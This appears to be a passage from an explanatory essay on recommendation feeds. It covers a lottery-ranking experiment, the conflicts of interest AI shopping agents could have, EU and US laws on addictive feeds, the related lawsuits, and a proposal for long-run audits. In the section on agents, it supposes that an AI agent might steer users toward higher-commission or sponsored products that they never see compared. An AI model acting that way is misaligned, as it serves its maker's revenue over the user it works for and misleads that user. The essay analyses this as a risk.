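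One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how much that person should value them. The other imitated a self-interested platform by favouring lotteries that the person would like but that cost little to provide. It would show a cautious person, for instance, safe lotteries with low average winnings at the top. Participants made ten choices with each algorithm, labelled only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

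The self-interested algorithm led people to choose lotteries worth $0.70 less on average. They took its top item only 21% of the time, compared with 45% for the algorithm that served their interests, so they evidently noticed some difference.

Schleef then gave everyone a dollar, which they could keep or spend on improving their chance of getting one of the algorithms for ten more choices. The chance started at 50%, and each extra percentage point cost two cents. On average people spent 14 cents in favour of the better algorithm.

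This doesn't mean they undervalued it. Only one of the ten choices could count for money, so going from a 50% chance to certainty cost $1 but raised expected winnings by only about 35 cents. Anyone who cared only about money should have spent nothing. The 14 cents raised the chance by seven percentage points, which was worth about five cents. People may have paid for a list that was less tiring to use, although they took about 18 seconds per choice with either algorithm.

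More importantly, what people paid was almost unrelated to how much the better algorithm had helped them. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers, but that selling better recommendations could be a viable business. These conclusions could both be true, which is a little worrying, because if customers will pay for an improvement but can't judge its size, a company can charge for a feed that is only slightly better or merely feels better.

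A real feed should be harder to judge than lotteries, which state their odds. But people in the experiment had only twenty choices to learn from and no information about how the algorithms worked. A seller would give customers something to compare if it published how many of its recommendations they were glad of a week later and had an outside auditor check the figure.

### Agents that browse and buy

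Personal AI agents could change who does the recommending. OpenAI's Dots, which compete with Meta's Muse, can browse the web and make purchases for their users. Such an agent might read a user's feed and pass on the ten posts worth seeing, or choose a pair of headphones without the user opening a shop. Griffith's question about who pays the company that makes it applies to such an agent too.

Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. A subscription gives the maker a reason to keep the customer satisfied, though it has the same weaknesses as subscriptions elsewhere. Commissions from sellers would also give the maker a reason to favour products that earn it more. If the headphones that suit a user best cost $80 and carry a 2% commission, while a slightly worse pair costs $95 and carries 10%, the maker would earn $1.60 from the first and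 $9.50 from the second. If a user spent $400 a month through their agent at an average commission of 5%, commissions would bring in as much as the subscription.

Advertising would create the same conflict, and Meta earns nearly all its revenue from it. An agent that advertisers pay for might choose well between two unsponsored products and still mention a sponsored one first. Meta would also have little reason to let Muse reduce the time people spend on Instagram, whereas OpenAI has no Instagram advertising revenue to lose.

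Delegation removes shoppers' main protection in Lee's model, which is the chance to see Amazon's recommendation and decline it. Someone who tells an agent to buy headphones sees only the pair that arrives and probably never learns about the other pair.

But agents are also unusually well placed to collect endorsement. An agent has a record of what it bought and whether the user returned it, and it can wait until they have had time to try the product before asking about it. Its maker could train it on the answers. To remove the conflict, the maker would also have to charge users a flat fee and either refuse commissions or pass them on to users as a discount.

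### What the laws ask of a feed

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, does not specify what recommenders should maximise. As Moehring and colleagues explain, platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommenders. Those with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they create, submit to audits, and offer a version of the recommender that isn't based on profiling the user. Few people use that version, either because they don't want it or because they don't find it. An EU official put the share of TikTok users who choose it at 0.2%, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026).

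The duty to reduce risks comes closer to requiring such a recommender. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the law through "rabbit holes". The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with videos about subjects such as sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission objects that viewing time counts for more than a user's express wish to see less of something. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal.

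That would in effect be a rule about the target. It still wouldn't require endorsement, since TikTok could rank by likes and shares. TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). It can now contest the findings or offer changes, and the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if the final decision goes against it. The Commission had already made preliminary findings about addictive design against TikTok in February, and these covered its recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It made similar preliminary findings against Meta in July (Eunews, 2026).

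American states have concentrated on minors. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James and Governor Hochul Release Final SAFE for Kids Act* describes addictive feeds as designed to keep people using a platform and coming back. But under New York's legal definition, a feed of users' posts is addictive if it selects them using stored information about the user or their past interactions, according to Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act*. California's newest law, AB 1709, defines addictive feeds similarly, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*.

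A fifteen-year-old's feed could learn from her viewing how to keep her watching, or it could learn from her weekly ratings what she will be glad to have seen. Both feeds use stored information about her, so both appear to meet the legal definition of an addictive feed. New York would allow either with a parent's consent, and California's new law would allow neither. New York exempts responses to express requests, so a feed that only followed her request for guitar lessons might be lawful. It also exempts chronological feeds and accounts she has chosen to follow, as Mondaq's *New York’s Final Rules For Kids Set A New Benchmark* notes. These laws may well reduce compulsive use, but they give companies no reason to build the second feed instead of the first.

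| Law | Rule on feeds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce risks; offer a feed without profiling | In force; findings on TikTok's and Meta's designs are preliminary |
| California SB 976 | No addictive feed for minors without a parent's consent | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; appeal hearing likely in spring |
| California AB 1709 | No addictive feed or autoplay for under-16s | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it |
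| New York SAFE for Kids Act | No addictive feed for minors without a parent's consent | Takes effect on 25 January 2027 |

### Is a feed speech?

Google, Meta and TikTok sued over AB 1709 on 4 November. Meta argues that the law would make the state the "editor, curator and controller" of online speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026). Katzenberger and Mak explain in *Meta, TikTok, Google sue to block California teen social media law* that the companies rely largely on a 2024 Supreme Court case about platforms' right to moderate and rank posts. They also cite Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

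However, Moehring and colleagues note that the Supreme Court did not decide whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". In late 2024 a federal court in California, ruling on SB 976, distinguished the parts of a feed that convey a point of view from functional parts such as optimising for time spent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that a judge again refused to block the law in August 2026 and described a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests.

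The idea that feeds mirror what users want is only partly accurate as a description of the engineering, because staff choose the ranking weights. The more companies insist that their feeds simply give people what they want, the weaker their claim to be exercising editorial judgement. A law requiring companies to rank by user endorsement would probably meet stronger objections than one restricting data, because it would dictate how they arrange speech.

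Some critics object on behalf of the users. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, argues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that SB 976 infringes teenagers' own right to receive recommended posts. TikTok's complaint over AB 1709, a newer law, describes a mother who has set a 30-minute daily limit and wants her fifteen-year-old to have a personalised feed of musicians and science teachers, a choice the law would overrule. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supports the law, answers that courts have been rejecting the industry's free-speech defence, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (2026).

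Meta has settled with the states that accused it of making Facebook and Instagram addictive to children. WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the terms, which include a default limit of two hours a day for minors, the option of a non-personalised feed and an independent auditor. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years. That averages at most $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, which the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) gives as $201 billion.

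Under one term, Meta's default limit drops to one hour and its payments rise if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar measures. A company that restrains its feed alone may send teenagers to its rivals, so it has more reason to act if they must act too. By early November, neither YouTube nor TikTok had joined, according to IBTimes UK. A law can bind all these companies at once, unlike an add-on or a subscription.

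### A proposal to measure the long run

Moehring and colleagues, the working group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, think that laws banning personalisation rule out better designs between engagement-optimised and non-personalised feeds. They would require platforms to offer at least one feed optimised for "long-term value", meaning what users want when they think ahead, and to make it the default for minors. A platform that didn't know what was valuable to minors would have to give them a non-personalised feed. Outside the United States, where speech law allows more regulation, they would make long-term value the default for adults too.

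Their most distinctive proposal is that each year a platform would freeze the service for a random group of users for at least twelve months, while everyone else received the usual changes. It would compare how many people in each group were still active after one, six and twelve months, along with their survey answers and measures of harm and well-being. Changes meant purely to prevent immediate harm, such as those that reduce suicidal thoughts, would go to both groups. The platform would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

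Suppose that after a year the frozen group spends 50 minutes a day on the app and is glad of 45% of them, while everyone else spends 54 minutes and is glad of 39%. The year's changes added four minutes of viewing a day but cut the time people were glad of by more than a minute. In an ordinary two-week test, the extra viewing would have counted as a success. The platform would have to reveal that the result was worse, but not what it had changed.

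A platform could cheat by neglecting the frozen group. If it stopped retraining the models that estimate relevance, that group's feed would grow stale and the new one would look good by comparison, so the auditor would have to inspect both feeds. Even an honest test would miss most of the effect on what people write, as shorter A/B tests do. It would also compare this year's feed only with last year's, so a feed that was bad and stayed equally bad would pass. A third group, with a feed ranked mainly by endorsement, would show what users were missing and how much revenue the company would lose by providing it.

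A harder objection is that the platform decides what counts as long-term value. Moehring and colleagues deliberately leave that choice to platforms, partly because of American speech law, and allow them to include daily use among their measures. A company could therefore call retention "value" and carry on much as before. But a legislature that required one particular measure might choose the wrong one. Edelson, in *A new framework for understanding algorithmic feeds and how to fix them*, admits that researchers don't yet know exactly how to make social media safer. This uncertainty is a reason to require platforms to measure long-term value before requiring them to meet a particular target.

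Auditors would also have to check the team metrics that Moehring and colleagues want published, since a platform could publish one set and judge its teams by another. A team whose bonuses depend only on engagement will optimise for little else, whatever the company says about value.

Governments can collect some of the evidence without help from platforms. British and Australian regulators already survey people about their experiences online. Moehring and colleagues cite a 2024 poll in which almost half of Generation Z users regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, but far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. Each month, a regulator could ask a random sample of people which of the previous week's videos and posts they were glad to have seen, and publish the results for each service. People would then know more about the feeds they were choosing between than Schleef's participants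 did.
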